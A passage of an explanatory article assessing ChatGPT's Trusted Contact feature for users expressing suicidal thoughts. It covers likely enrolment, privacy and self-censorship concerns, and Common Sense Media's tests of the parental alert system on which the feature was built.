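Raila also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up Trusted Contact when someone types about suicidal thoughts and seems very distressed. The suggestion would reach the right people, but possibly too late for that crisis, because no alert can go out until the contact accepts the invitation. A friend could accept within minutes, but if they don't see the invitation until the next morning, they can't get an alert about the night before.

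OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no number, and it doesn't appear to have published one since. The phrase could describe a small share of users. If 1% of today's 1.2 billion weekly users had signed up, that would be 12 million people, which a company could fairly call good for an optional safety setting, but the other 99% would not be covered. Similar tools give little reason to expect wide adoption. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that parental controls, particularly on social media, fail to help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

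Working out how many people at risk Trusted Contact covers requires knowing what share of users who write about suicidal plans or intent have enrolled. Even a published enrollment total wouldn't show this, because these users could be more or less likely to enroll than everyone else. OpenAI could calculate the share from its own records.

### Would people at risk sign up?

Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before they are in an emergency. Ursula Whiteside tried setting it up and found the steps simple, but thought she might have struggled if she had been very upset.

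Whiteside also has some evidence that people want it. Earlier in 2026, she and her colleagues asked focus groups of people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt how chatbots could serve them better. Participants wanted to choose in advance, while they were thinking clearly, someone they could reach when the thoughts became overwhelming. But they came from her organisation's peer support groups, so they had already told other people about their suicidal thoughts. They are probably among the people most likely to sign up, and many of them already have someone to call without ChatGPT's help.

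Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, is less sure about people who have never told anyone. She told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and she doubts that a chatbot can get them past that belief. A chatbot also can't help someone decide whom to choose the way a trained professional can. She still sees the feature as another opportunity for human support.

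*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) supports Lockman's doubt. The researchers analysed Reddit posts about using AI for mental health problems and surveyed 202 people who had recently had such problems. People most often turned to AI because they feared that telling someone else would burden the people they loved, lead to judgment, or set off consequences they couldn't control. Being unable to get care was a less common reason.

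To use Trusted Contact, they have to accept all of those risks. They have to tell a friend or relative that they might one day need checking on, and then let OpenAI decide when to send the message. Someone who uses ChatGPT because nobody else will find out has good reason not to turn the setting on. The people who most need another person to know are therefore probably less likely than average to enrol, although Whiteside's focus groups show that this isn't true of everyone with suicidal thoughts.

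The professionals OpenAI quoted at the launch were more positive. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, said that choosing a trusted person in advance can make it easier to reach out, while leaving the choice with the user. His association had worked with OpenAI on the feature, so his view isn't independent, but the argument is sound. If the feature had existed and Sophie Rottenberg had been willing to name her best friend or one of her parents, it could have alerted that person.

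### Privacy, and whether alerts make people say less

In a May 2026 article, NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, asked whether people would stop confiding in ChatGPT once it could alert someone. Samir Parikh, a psychiatrist at Fortis Healthcare, told NDTV that a therapist weighs many things before involving another person, ideally with the patient's consent. Nimesh Desai, another psychiatrist, questioned whether an algorithm could detect the nuances of disturbed thinking. NDTV added that reviewers would need to understand Indian and other cultures.

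OpenAI's safeguards address part of this. Users opt in and can leave whenever they like, a person checks every alert, and the contact never sees the chat. But users consent when they set up the feature, perhaps months before a crisis, so they can't weigh the particular situation. The chat also isn't hidden from OpenAI's reviewers. The contact loses a little privacy too, because the user has to provide the contact's email address before the contact has agreed to anything.

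NDTV gives no data to support its worry about self-censorship, and there seems to be no published evidence on whether Trusted Contact has changed what people tell ChatGPT. The worry is still reasonable, because an enrolled user who gets one warning learns roughly what triggers it and can phrase things more vaguely next time or switch to another chatbot. People who never enrolled could also hold back. NDTV described ChatGPT as possibly "a mandatory reporter", which a reader might take to mean that it reports everyone, but the feature can't alert anyone about a user who hasn't chosen a contact.

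Self-censorship would also lower OpenAI's estimate even if nobody felt better, because people would hint at suicidal thoughts instead of stating them. OpenAI is well placed to test for this because it released Trusted Contact gradually, so for a while some users had access and others didn't. If the order was close to random, comparing how often the two groups wrote openly about suicide would show whether merely being offered the feature made people more guarded. OpenAI could also check whether enrolled users stop writing about suicide after a warning, though some would stop because they had called their contact, which is the warning's purpose.

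### Tests of the alerts for parents

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of Trusted Contact. The closest evidence is about the older system OpenAI built it on, which alerts parents who have linked their account to their teenager's.

For its report *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for children, created more than a dozen new accounts with teenage ages and linked each one to a parent's account. Testers then posed as teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, and were explicit about it from the first few exchanges. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received an alert.

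In separate testing that lasted weeks, the parent accounts received four alerts. The two sent before OpenAI introduced its new teen mode in August 2026 arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The two sent after the launch both arrived within an hour. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any single conversation is.

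OpenAI disputes the results. It told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and some of the new accounts hadn't been linked that long. Others had, and the non-profit stood by its conclusion. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), an OpenAI representative said the delay happens only once and allows time to check that the adult is the parent. After that, the company has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour.

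The headline's "two alerts across 450 prompts" makes the system look worse than the test justifies. All 450 prompts came from one account, and the psychiatrists who graded them beforehand judged that 199 didn't call for a crisis resource. A parent also doesn't need a new alert for every message. The dozen accounts that produced no alerts are better evidence of a problem. Account history could explain the difference, but so could the type of plan, because the new accounts were free and the ones that produced alerts were paid.

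If Trusted Contact's monitoring also needs weeks of warning signs, it would miss an adult who has used ChatGPT only for work and one night mentions a suicide plan for the first time. OpenAI hasn't said whether the two systems share software or thresholds, so it may not work that way. Faster alerts are possible. In Common Sense Media's tests of AI mental health apps made for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

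Testers could study Trusted Contact more easily than the parental alerts, because they could tell from the warning to the user that the monitoring had flagged a conversation, even if no alert followed. But every convincing test would add a fictional crisis to the reviewers' queue of real ones. OpenAI could avoid this by giving outside researchers a copy of the monitoring software that isn't connected to the reviewers.
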